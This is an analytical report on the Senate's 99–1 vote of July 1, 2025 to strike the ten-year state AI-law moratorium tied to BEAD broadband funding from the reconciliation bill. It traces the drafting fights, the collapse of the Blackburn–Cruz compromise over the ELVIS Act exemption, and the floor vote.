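# The Senate's 99–1 vote to strike the AI moratorium, July 1, 2025

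## What was the Senate being asked to remove?

Before dawn on July 1, 2025, the United States Senate voted 99–1 to delete Section 40012 from the Republican budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The section would have offered states federal money on the condition that they stop enforcing their own artificial intelligence laws for ten years.

Congress had passed no general AI statute by the summer of 2025, and the states had been writing their own. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state laws at nearly 100, with nearly 1,000 more pending. When federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption, it often replaces the state rules with a national one, but the proposed moratorium included no such rule.

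The moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Most legislation there needs 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets a package that changes spending, revenues or the debt limit pass with a simple majority instead, according to Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress*. This bill eventually passed 51–50.

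The Byrd rule limits this shortcut by barring provisions that do not affect the budget, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to their policy purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, reviews the text for violations. Before final passage, senators may also offer as many amendments as they like in a long run of rapid votes called a vote-a-rama, so any senator who disliked a section could try to force a vote on removing it. Punchbowl News' *Up next for the Senate* reported that Majority Leader John Thune called senators back for this one at 9 a.m. on Monday, June 30, instead of running it overnight as usual. It still ran through the night, lasting 27 hours by the count of Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

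### From a flat ban to a condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a pause on state AI laws at a hearing in May 2025. The House acted first. Its Energy and Commerce Committee approved a moratorium on May 13, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, and Center for American Progress Action locates the text in section 43201(c) of the House bill. It was a direct ten-year ban, under which "no state or political subdivision may enforce" a law regulating AI, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists the narrow exceptions, which included generally applicable laws and measures that promote AI. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215–214, according to Wikipedia's *One Big Beautiful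 Bill Act*.

An order to the states neither spends nor raises money, so it was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule. On June 5, Cruz's committee released a different design, built on the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), the federal grant program for extending high-speed internet. The U.S. Code authorizes $42.45 billion for BEAD. Fulton reported in *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* that the new language dropped the House ban and added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure. States that regulated AI would risk losing broadband money.

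Getting this past the parliamentarian took several rounds. On June 25 the committee published a revision that renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to BEAD funding. The parliamentarian had accepted those changes, according to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an article from the think tank Center for American Progress. A day later, Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the revision might break the rules after all and should be rewritten, the think tank noted. New text followed on June 27. In a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, Cruz welcomed another ruling in his favor and said, "The issue is settled."

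Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, disagreed. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* identified two defects on which the parliamentarian had apparently not ruled, one of which was the moratorium's effect on existing broadband grants. They considered both still relevant to the June 30 text.

The provision reached the floor as part of amendment No. 2360, which Thune proposed on June 28 for Senator Lindsey Graham and which the Congressional Record (2025) prints as a replacement for everything after the bill's enacting clause. The contents list reproduced in Hill Heat's *Midnight Emission* (2025) gives the title of section 40012 as "Support for artificial intelligence under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program," which mentions the funding but not the condition attached to it. The operative text of Blackburn and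 Cantwell's amendment was "Strike section 40012," so it deleted the $500 million along with the pause.

### What a state would have traded for the money

The mechanism is easiest to follow in the Senate Commerce Committee's June 25 draft, *Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*, where the provision was still numbered 0012.

The provision appropriated $500 million in new BEAD funds, including $25 million for negotiating bulk-purchase agreements for AI infrastructure, called "master services agreements" in the draft. It also expanded the program's purposes so that broadband grants could also pay for building and deploying AI infrastructure.

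In return, a state could not enforce for ten years any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making." The limit also applied to cities and counties. A state could still pass an AI law but could not enforce it during the ten years.

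Under the moratorium, states could still enforce laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement for it. They could charge reasonable, cost-based fees that treated AI like comparable systems. They could also apply requirements that came from federal law or from "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law." A fraud statute that doesn't mention AI would presumably have remained enforceable as a generally applicable law. Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI probably would not have, because it applies specifically to that technology.

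The Commerce Department would have handled enforcement. States would have had to certify in their regular BEAD reports that they were complying. If a state was not, the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, could "deobligate" its grants, which means canceling the legal commitment to provide the money. This power was discretionary, so a state in breach might have kept all its funding or lost a great deal of it, depending on the administration.

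Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that companies and other private parties could probably sue to stop a participating state from enforcing a covered law, without waiting for the department to act. The pause was worded as a plain prohibition and did not make the loss of grants the only remedy. They cited *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, a 1992 Supreme Court case, to show that courts had allowed such suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. If they were right, a state that took the money and later changed its mind could be sued for ignoring the condition even if the Commerce Secretary was lenient.

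### How much of the $42 billion was at risk

Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to the new money. His committee stated that a state that did not ask for a share of the $500 million would not have to observe the pause, which was therefore "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states." *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports his office's statement that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this reading.

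Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that all BEAD funding would depend on states pausing their AI laws. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, a memo on the June 25 draft, she based this claim on the draft's wording. The draft barred new commitments of any "amounts made available to carry out this section," and "this section" meant the whole BEAD statute, including its existing funding. The bar also applied to subgrantees, the internet providers and contractors who would build the networks. NTIA had committed funds to the states, but no state had yet committed any to a subgrantee, so on her reading every project would stall until the state certified that it had paused its AI laws. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and AI laws already in force. It would have had to certify compliance even if it never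 applied for money from the new fund.

Cantwell's reading of the June 25 text was the stronger one. The words "this section" are hard to confine to one new appropriation, and neither the certification requirement nor the power to cancel grants exempted states that declined the new money. But the pause itself bound only states that received a commitment of BEAD money on or after the date the law took effect, so a state with an earlier grant could arguably certify that it was in compliance because nothing applied to it. The Center for American Progress, which shared Cantwell's reading, replied that NTIA could reject the certification. NTIA also still had to approve each state's final plan before releasing most of the money, which gave it a lot of leverage over governors who wanted to start building.

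The June 27 rewrite dealt with nearly every passage that the Center for American Progress had flagged, by the think tank's own account. The changes probably took the same form as in *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, a five-year compromise version of the section from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. In that text, the bar on new commitments, the pause and the certification all refer to the new $500 million instead of "this section." NTIA could cancel a state's grants for breaching the pause only if the state had been "obligated any funds" from that appropriation.

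As Cruz said, a state that declined the new money was outside the scheme. But once a state accepted a share, the power to cancel covered all "grant funds awarded" to it, which does not fit his other claim that only the $500 million was at risk. Bullock and Arnold had made this point about the earlier draft: a state that took any part of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even unintentionally, could lose all of its BEAD money. By accepting, Utah would have put its $317 million at risk along with its share of the new fund, which would have been about $10 million if the fund were split evenly among the fifty states.

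On June 30 Cantwell was still arguing that all $42.45 billion could be subject to the condition, and Cruz was still denying it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The Center for American Progress was also still worried that the phrase introducing the appropriation, "In addition to any amounts otherwise appropriated to the Program," might bring the earlier money back under the condition. That reading seems strained, because the phrase distinguishes the $500 million from earlier funds, and a court would have little reason to treat it as merging them.

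### The case for a freeze, and the case against it

Supporters pointed out that AI products cross state lines. A developer that sells one model nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, which leaves that state's legislature governing people who never elected it. Cruz wrote in a one-page summary, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025), that no single state should be able to "set AI rules for the entire country." The Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, named California and Colorado as the states it had in mind.

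The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the American Innovators Network, a startup group, argued that the burden would fall hardest on small companies because they cannot afford lawyers to handle a patchwork of conflicting rules. The Trump administration put more weight on rivalry with China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, both backed the moratorium. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the bill "non-negotiable for our national security." Large technology firms also supported the moratorium, in part through trade associations such as the Consumer Technology Association, which argued that a ten-year pause would give Congress time to write a national framework.

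The worry about conflicting laws was reasonable, but the statements that Cruz's committee collected included no estimate of what existing state laws were costing anyone. Lutnick promised "a single national standard" that would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws," but the final version was voluntary, so it could deliver that only if every state joined. California had little reason to suspend its AI laws for a share of $500 million. The Center for American Progress took Lutnick's promise as a sign that his department would use any ambiguity to pressure all fifty states to comply.

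Opposition outside the Senate was broad and included much of the Republican Party in the states. Inside Privacy counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. A hearing record published by the U.S. Congress includes a letter that the attorneys general's national association sent to House Speaker Mike Johnson and others on May 16, six days before the House vote.

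Opponents objected mainly that no federal law would replace what the states gave up. The June 25 text supports this objection. It defines AI, provides money and suspends state enforcement, but it places no duty on companies that build or use AI and sets Congress no deadline for writing a national law. The exemption for requirements under federal law had little value because federal law required so little. The Center for American Progress warned that states would lose the means to act against automated firings and AI-driven denials of health insurance claims. Cruz's committee answered that participating states would keep their technology-neutral laws, including those on privacy and child safety online. That answered only part of the objection, because legislators had passed many of the laws at issue after finding the general ones inadequate for AI.

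Swift and Whitford (2025), in *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement*, reported that Republican legislators from six states thought the measure violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. This objection is weaker against an offer that a state can refuse than against an order. The fight over the $42 billion mattered so much partly because a governor can turn down $10 million far more easily than $317 million.

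By late June the moratorium's opponents ranged from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, Cantwell noted in the Senate Commerce Committee's release after the vote, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On June 18 she and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had held a virtual roundtable with the attorneys general of their two states on what the moratorium would mean for consumers.

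## Why did the Blackburn–Cruz compromise collapse?

Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a state law and pass a federal bill. Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, usually called the ELVIS Act, took effect on July 1, 2024, and lets performers sue people who imitate their voices without permission, with AI or otherwise. Her federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, would require online platforms to guard minors against certain harms. As chairman of the Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz could advance or delay that bill.

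In the last week of June, Blackburn privately offered Cruz a trade. Axios (2025) saw the proposal and reported that it cut the pause from ten years to two. The proposal also exempted civil tort rules, children's online safety laws and any existing state AI law, including the ELVIS Act. The exemption for existing laws would have protected the ELVIS Act no matter how much it burdened AI companies.

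Cruz maintained that his text did not affect the ELVIS Act "in any way," according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. A deal with Blackburn could also bring in other Republicans' votes. Lindsey Graham told the publication he was looking to Cruz and Blackburn to resolve the issue, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said she would probably stay with Cruz if he was right about the Tennessee law.

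Blackburn and Cruz reached a compromise on Sunday, June 29. Blackburn dropped her plan to strip the moratorium from the bill and announced that Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals." In the same statement, which Axios published, she said she looked forward to working with him to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, cites a Politico report that she agreed to the compromise partly because she thought it would improve that bill's chances. TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, applauded the agreement.

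### What amendment No. 2602 changed

The Congressional Record prints the full text of the compromise, Amendment No. 2602. The amendment kept the link to broadband money but cut the pause from ten years to five, counted from the day the bill became law. A state that first took the money in 2028 would have had to suspend its AI laws for only about two years.

The more contentious change was to the exemption for generally applicable laws, those that do not single out AI. No. 2602 added examples: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

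To qualify, a law also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" while serving its own wider purpose. The amendment did not define "undue" or "disproportionate" or give courts a standard of comparison. Courts might have weighed a law's burden on AI against its burden on other technologies, or against its intended benefits. Which comparison they chose would matter a great deal for the ELVIS Act.

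### Would the exemption have saved the ELVIS Act?

The ELVIS Act gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Its definition of "voice" covers any sound readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether it contains "the actual voice or a simulation." Anyone who violates the right can be sued on three grounds.

One ground for liability is using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness in advertising or fundraising without consent. Tennessee had a law of this kind from 1984, and the ELVIS Act added voices to it. The rule applies whether or not AI is used, and much of the conduct it forbids involves no AI. It would probably have stayed in force for that reason and because No. 2602 listed right-of-publicity laws by name.

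The Act also makes people liable for publishing, performing or distributing a person's voice or likeness while knowing that the person did not authorize it, and this rule doesn't depend on technology either. The law firm Dickinson Wright pointed out in *Suspicious Minds* that the Act's definition of voice may also make human imitators, such as cover bands, liable. The same act has the same consequences for a human mimic as for an AI user. The argument that the burden is disproportionate is therefore fairly weak, even if most defendants turn out to be AI users because AI has made convincing imitation easy.

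The last ground covers anyone who distributes an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology, service, or device" whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorize it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), another law firm, wrote that this provision "takes direct aim at AI platforms." Few products besides AI cloning software fit the description.

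Bullock and Arnold published the case against the exemption at 9:55 p.m. on June 29, the night of the deal. They argued that the ELVIS Act targets AI systems and their outputs almost exclusively, and that AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects. They reasoned that its burden on AI is therefore disproportionate, and that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely lose their protection. Critics repeated the point throughout the next day, arguing that a law written to stop a harm from AI is meant to burden AI.

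One way around this was to read the condition as limiting only the last item on the list, "a body of common law," meaning the rules judges build up case by case. Bullock and Arnold thought this reading unlikely. A comma separates the condition from the list, which suggests that the condition applies to every item. Common law is also general and seldom burdens one technology more than others, so the condition would have had little effect if it applied to nothing else.

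A defender of the text had some good answers. The words "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in the ELVIS Act, and two of its three grounds apply to people who use no software at all, so "almost exclusively" is an overstatement. No. 2602 also gave voice and likeness laws as examples of generally applicable laws, and a court would hesitate to read the condition so broadly that the example had no effect. The idea of a moratorium originated at the R Street Institute, whose *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* similarly argued that the new wording only clarified an existing exemption. The think tank expected states to stretch that exemption to keep regulating AI under another name.

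The defender could also argue that the burden is modest for a law meant to stop voice cloning. The toolmaker provision requires knowledge and applies only to products made mainly to imitate a particular person, so the maker of a general music generator would probably not be covered. The Act also allows news, criticism, satire and parody where the First Amendment protects them.

Another, more technical defense was that the pause barred states and localities from enforcing their laws, whereas under the ELVIS Act the performer or the record company sues. However, No. 2602 included "civil liability" among the requirements that a state law could not impose on AI outside the exemptions, which suggests that its drafters had private suits in mind too.

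A court might well have kept the first two grounds and suspended the one for toolmakers. A singer could then have sued the person who posted a fake song but might have had no claim against the seller of the cloning software. Even a complete victory for Tennessee would have come only after litigation, since Bullock and Arnold expected companies to go to court over whether the exemption covered the Act. The compromise created this doubt even though it was supposed to remove a similar one from the previous draft, about whether the ELVIS Act was "generally applicable."

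### The objections of June 30

Advocacy groups took Bullock and Arnold's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, according to Transformer. The same day, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to John Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urging them to strike the moratorium. The signatories argued that many recent state laws, such as the ELVIS Act, respond to problems created by algorithms and AI, so they "burden AI systems by design" and fall outside the exemption. They also predicted that many states would turn down the money, leaving the patchwork of state laws intact.

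The NAACP and Greenpeace USA signed, and so did conservative groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy and the Institute for Family Studies. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, was the first signatory. In a separate statement, it complained that the senators had written the new language without its input and released it late at night. Songwriters of North America objected that any moratorium would weaken protections for creators. Both statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. They were awkward for Blackburn, who had presented the deal as a way to protect children and creators.

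The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a research and advocacy group, made the same point about laws like the ELVIS Act. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, called No. 2602 "dangerously worse than the original version" in one respect, because even long-standing common law would now have to pass the burden test. That reading was fair, since the earlier drafts had exempted common law without any such test.

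Maria Cantwell called the amendment "Section 230 on steroids," a reference to the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for their users' posts. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she warned that states, school districts and parents would have to prove that a law did not unduly burden a technology company. She thought this would affect thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies.

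Some of her claims were stronger than others. No. 2602 did not specify who had the burden of proof. She also predicted the end of state robocall laws, some dating from the 1980s. But a machine that dials numbers and plays a recording hardly counts as an automated decision system, because it issues no score or recommendation. Her better example was state laws on the algorithms that choose what children see on social media. These algorithms fit the definition, and laws that restrict them burden them directly.

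The attack from the right began on Monday morning, according to *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's report for The Verge. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a lawyer who heads the conservative Article III Project, called Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and asked for the first hour of Bannon's program, *War Room*. Bannon had assumed that if the compromise satisfied Blackburn, it would satisfy his audience. Davis told him that the compromise was "actually worse than the original."

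Bannon and Davis spent hours on air attacking what they called "AI amnesty" for technology companies and urging listeners to call their senators. Davis later claimed that 3,000 people had contacted Senate offices 9,000 times. The two also said a "semi-truck sized" loophole would end legal protections for children and content creators, an argument the coalition also made.

Davis also told the Associated Press that he had texted President Trump and advised him to stay neutral, despite what he described as heavy pressure from Cruz, Howard Lutnick and David Sacks. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025) describes his effort as part of a longer campaign by Republican governors, state legislators and the Heritage Foundation.

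### Blackburn withdraws

After Davis's hour on air, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. By his account, he promised her his audience's support and told her, "don't think you have to compromise." At about 2 p.m. a technology lobbyist texted Nguyen that Blackburn seemed likely to offer an amendment to strip the moratorium. Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on his program that she had abandoned the compromise, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it.

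Blackburn confirmed at about 8 p.m. that the compromise had collapsed. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduced her written statement, in which she thanked Cruz for his efforts but concluded that the people who most needed protection could not accept the wording. She warned that the provision might let large technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives." Until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework that would override state law, she wrote, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

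Her complaint about the language fits the timing of her reversal. The legal critique was new on Sunday night, and by Monday groups that spoke for children and songwriters had rejected the deal. According to Transformer, she was willing to compromise while she believed the exemptions worked, and backed out once it became clear that they did not. Her point about waiting for Congress cannot explain the change by itself, because Congress had not passed those bills on Sunday either. It is an argument against any moratorium, including the one she had just negotiated. By Monday night she had stopped asking for better wording. When Axios asked whether talks on the text were continuing, her spokesperson said she now supported removing the provision.

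Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists gave Nguyen another explanation, crediting the outcome entirely to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, also endorsed this account. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to back out. Nobody outside the conversations can rule out either account, and the timing doesn't help much, because the legal critique and Bannon's call both came before the first reports that she was wavering. The two explanations are also compatible. Bannon may have given her political cover to act on an objection she already shared, or he may have made staying in the deal look too politically risky. In a July 7 article, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and Conservatives*, Blackburn (2025) defended the removal of the moratorium by pointing to the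 ELVIS Act and did not mention the compromise.

Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already filed an amendment to strip the moratorium. Their amendment needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. At about 9 p.m. Blackburn filed her own, No. 2814, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky also opposed the moratorium, and Susan Collins of Maine became the fourth Republican against it when she signed on to Blackburn's amendment. Cruz told Punchbowl News "The night is young" when asked about Blackburn's withdrawal from the compromise.

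## What happened on the floor, and why did Cruz vote yes and Tillis no?

The Senate reached the AI provision a little after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, about eight hours after Blackburn announced the end of the compromise. Going by the vote numbers in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), senators had already taken 33 roll-call votes since Monday morning and had not adopted an amendment in any of them.

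John Thune then obtained unanimous consent for the next six amendments. The Blackburn–Cruz compromise, No. 2602, came first, and Blackburn's No. 2814, which deleted the whole section, came second. The agreement barred changes to either amendment before its vote. Senators therefore expected to vote on a five-year pause and then on eliminating the pause.

### The exchange before the vote

Cruz called up No. 2602 and gave a short, angry speech, which the Congressional Record prints in full. "A few hours ago, we had an agreement," he said. He said that President Trump had called it "terrific" and that it protected children and creative artists, and he blamed "outside interests" for its collapse. His list of people and groups who hated the deal or the moratorium included Communist China, California governor Gavin Newsom, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass, New York mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani,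 national teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and "transgender groups."

Every opponent Cruz named was foreign or on the left. Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had fought the moratorium. He also left out Steve Bannon and Mike Davis.

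Cruz did not name Blackburn either, though he plainly had her in mind. "In this body, your word is your currency," he said, adding that the deal "would have passed easily" but that "the other side backed out." He then withdrew No. 2602 because, he said, "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter," and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote.

Blackburn thanked Cruz for his work and said there had been "problems with the language" of the compromise. She regretted that she and Cruz had not found a version that protected governors, state legislators and attorneys general, or satisfied the House members who had raised concerns. Her main argument was that Congress "has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology." It had failed to pass an online privacy law, the NO FAKES Act on digital imitations of people, and the COPIED Act on tracing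 the origin of digital content. Meanwhile, the states had acted to protect children online and the voices and likenesses of entertainers, broadcasters and authors.

This went further than her written statement of Monday evening, in which she had treated state laws as necessary until Congress passed its own. On the floor she doubted that the Senate could pass any. The presiding officer told her twice that her time had expired. She wished everyone a happy Independence Day and asked for "the yeas and nays," a recorded vote that the Constitution requires when one-fifth of the members present want one. The presiding officer found enough support, the clerk called the roll, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 (vote 363).

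### The date and the cosponsors

Accounts differ on the date and time of the vote. CNN (2025) placed it on Monday night. The Record files it under June 30 because it dates a sitting by the day it begins, and the Senate had not adjourned since Monday morning. The *Daily Digest* entry covers both calendar days. The action log in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) shows that Blackburn submitted the amendment on June 30, and that on July 1 she proposed it and the Senate agreed to it. Brown and O'Brien put the vote after 4 a.m., and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) puts it at around 4:30.

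Sources disagree about who cosponsored the amendment. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Blackburn offered it "for herself and Ms. Cantwell," then had three cosponsors added: the Democrats Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Andy Kim of New Jersey, and the Republican Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. CNN named Ed Markey as a cosponsor, EPIC named Susan Collins, and Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) named both.

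In *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025), Markey described himself as a cosponsor of the adopted version, but his name is not on the official list. He and Cantwell had a separate amendment, which a letter from the ACLU (2025), the civil liberties group, identifies as No. 2763. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee release that she introduced that one with Markey and then "the same amendment" with Blackburn. Because Markey had worked on the same proposal under another number, his claim is fair as a description of his part in the effort.

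The official cosponsors of Amendment No. 2814 are Cantwell, Klobuchar, Murkowski and Kim. Collins is not listed, although two outlets independently reported that she had joined Blackburn. She probably did agree to support the amendment, but her office or Blackburn's may never have made the formal request to add her.

### What the roll call changed

A voice vote, as Cruz suggested, would also have removed section 40012 from the bill. Voice votes were an ordinary way to settle amendments that night. Shortly before the AI vote, Joni Ernst of Iowa offered No. 2372, which barred unemployment benefits for people who had earned $1 million or more. Ron Wyden of Oregon spoke against it, raised a point of order and asked for a roll call. He then withdrew the objection and accepted a voice vote, and the amendment passed. Soon after the AI vote, Wyden immediately accepted No. 2790, in which John Kennedy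 of Louisiana moved up the date for checking Medicaid rolls against a federal list of dead people, and the Senate adopted it.

Ernst's amendment shows that a voice vote can hide real opposition, since the Record doesn't show how many senators disliked it. If the Senate had struck the moratorium by voice vote, there would have been no count or list of names, and nobody outside the chamber could have learned that Thom Tillis had wanted to keep it.

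Blackburn prevented a voice vote by asking for a roll call, Axios reported, though another senator might have asked if she hadn't. Advocacy groups wanted a record of how each senator voted. The ACLU had told senators that it would score their votes on the Cantwell–Markey amendment, counting them in its ratings of members of Congress, which it could not do with a voice vote.

The request also made Blackburn's amendment one of only three that the Senate adopted by roll call in the whole session. It was the only one to pass without the vice president's vote. The other two, both Republican leadership texts, passed 51–50 with him voting.

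### How many Republicans it took

Blackburn's amendment, like Cantwell and Markey's, needed four Republican votes on top of the Democratic caucus's 47 to pass. With three, the vote would have been tied, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it.

Three amendments failed 50–50 in the same session, each one vote short. The closest parallel to Blackburn's was No. 2585, from Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, which had the same form. It read "Strike section 90103" and would have removed $100 million for the White House budget office.

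Some motions to strike needed 60 votes. When Patty Murray of Washington tried to delete the provision cutting off money to Planned Parenthood, a senator raised a point of order that the change would exceed a committee's spending limit. Waiving it takes 60 votes, and she had 49. Blackburn's amendment to delete section 40012 would have canceled $500 million in spending, so the same point of order had little chance against it, and the Record shows no point of order against the amendment.

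Enough Republicans had come out against the moratorium by Monday night to remove it:

| Republican | Position before the vote |
|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee) | Wrote to Thune against the provision, then negotiated the compromise and abandoned it |
| Josh Hawley (Missouri) | Signed Blackburn's letter and vowed on Bannon's program to get the provision out |
| Rand Paul (Kentucky) | Promised to support an amendment to remove it |
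| Ron Johnson (Wisconsin) | Opposed it publicly |
| Susan Collins (Maine) | Joined Blackburn's amendment, according to press reports |
| Lisa Murkowski (Alaska) | Official cosponsor of Blackburn's amendment |

The Texas Tribune is the main source for the positions of the first four. In the week before the vote, it described them as among the most ardent opponents of the moratorium. Inside Global Tech also listed Hawley and Johnson as public opponents. Murkowski's name appears in the Record for the same sitting as the vote, so she may have signed on very late.

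The six Republicans and all 47 Democrats would have made 53 votes to delete the section. The Texas Tribune reported only that "most" Democrats appeared to support this, but the opponents could have lost two votes and still won. CalMatters (2025) similarly concluded that a few Republican defections were enough because the party's majority was so slim.

John Cornyn, the other Texas senator, was a likely seventh. He told the Tribune that he had "been concerned" about the provision's effect on his state's new AI law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* reported that he doubted it would pass. But he was also reluctant to have Congress regulate AI and had not committed to removing the section.

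Some of the other 46 Republicans who voted yes had been undecided, and others had probably never needed to take a position, so they had not all been silent supporters of Cruz. The public count is enough to explain why the moratorium lost, but not why it lost by 98 votes.

### Would the compromise have "passed easily"?

Cruz's claim is hard to test because Republican leaders did not publish their count of likely votes, but senators' public positions allow a partial check.

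The compromise, No. 2602, could have passed if Blackburn had kept to the deal, but not easily. If every Democrat had voted no along with Hawley, Paul and Johnson, the result would have been 50–50, and Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie in its favor. One more Republican no vote would have defeated it. Collins or Murkowski might have cast that vote, although neither is known to have opposed the compromise while Blackburn still supported it.

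Cruz may have had a better reason for confidence. A senator who disliked any pause might still have preferred five years with more exemptions to ten years with fewer, and could have voted for No. 2602 before trying to delete the section. Trump's approval, if Cruz reported it accurately, would have helped persuade hesitant Republicans. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media and an opponent of the moratorium, told reporters that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived."

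But even if the compromise had passed, Cantwell and Markey could still have called up their own amendment to strike the moratorium. Cruz would then have had to hold that amendment to 50 votes. With Hawley, Paul and Johnson against him, he could not have lost another Republican, and Blackburn could be the fifty-first vote.

There was also a procedural risk, because the Byrd rule applies to amendments too. If a senator objects under the rule and the chair agrees, the amendment falls unless 60 senators vote to waive it. John Cornyn's Medicaid amendment failed that session despite winning 56 votes. Blackburn had lost an amendment with 53 votes a few hours earlier that would have barred federal Medicaid money for people without verified citizenship or immigration status.

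Nobody raised such an objection against No. 2602. The *Daily Digest* lists it only as withdrawn. The parliamentarian had approved the ten-year version in June, but the compromise rewrote the exemptions. Arnold and Bullock thought even the earlier text had unresolved Byrd rule problems. If an objection had succeeded, Cruz would have needed seven Democrats even with every Republican behind him. His prediction of an easy win would hold only if nobody objected or the chair rejected the objection.

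### Why Cruz voted to delete his own provision

Cruz gave no reason on the floor for his yes vote. His remark about colleagues who would rather not vote explains why he withdrew the compromise and proposed a voice vote. After Blackburn asked for the roll call, he had to either support the deletion he had just recommended or oppose it in a vote he expected to lose.

The usual explanation is that Cruz no longer had the votes. TIME's *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reported that Republicans dropped the idea when it became clear that "it did not have the numbers." The public count supports this explanation.

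That explains why Cruz stopped fighting, but he could still have voted no, as Tillis did. He probably also wanted to protect his allies. A Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have gone on record against 17 of the party's governors, for a provision that was about to be struck. Some of Cruz's supporters might have felt obliged to join him if he had voted no, and his yes vote made it easy for them all to vote yes. This is an inference, though it fits his remark about colleagues who preferred not to vote.

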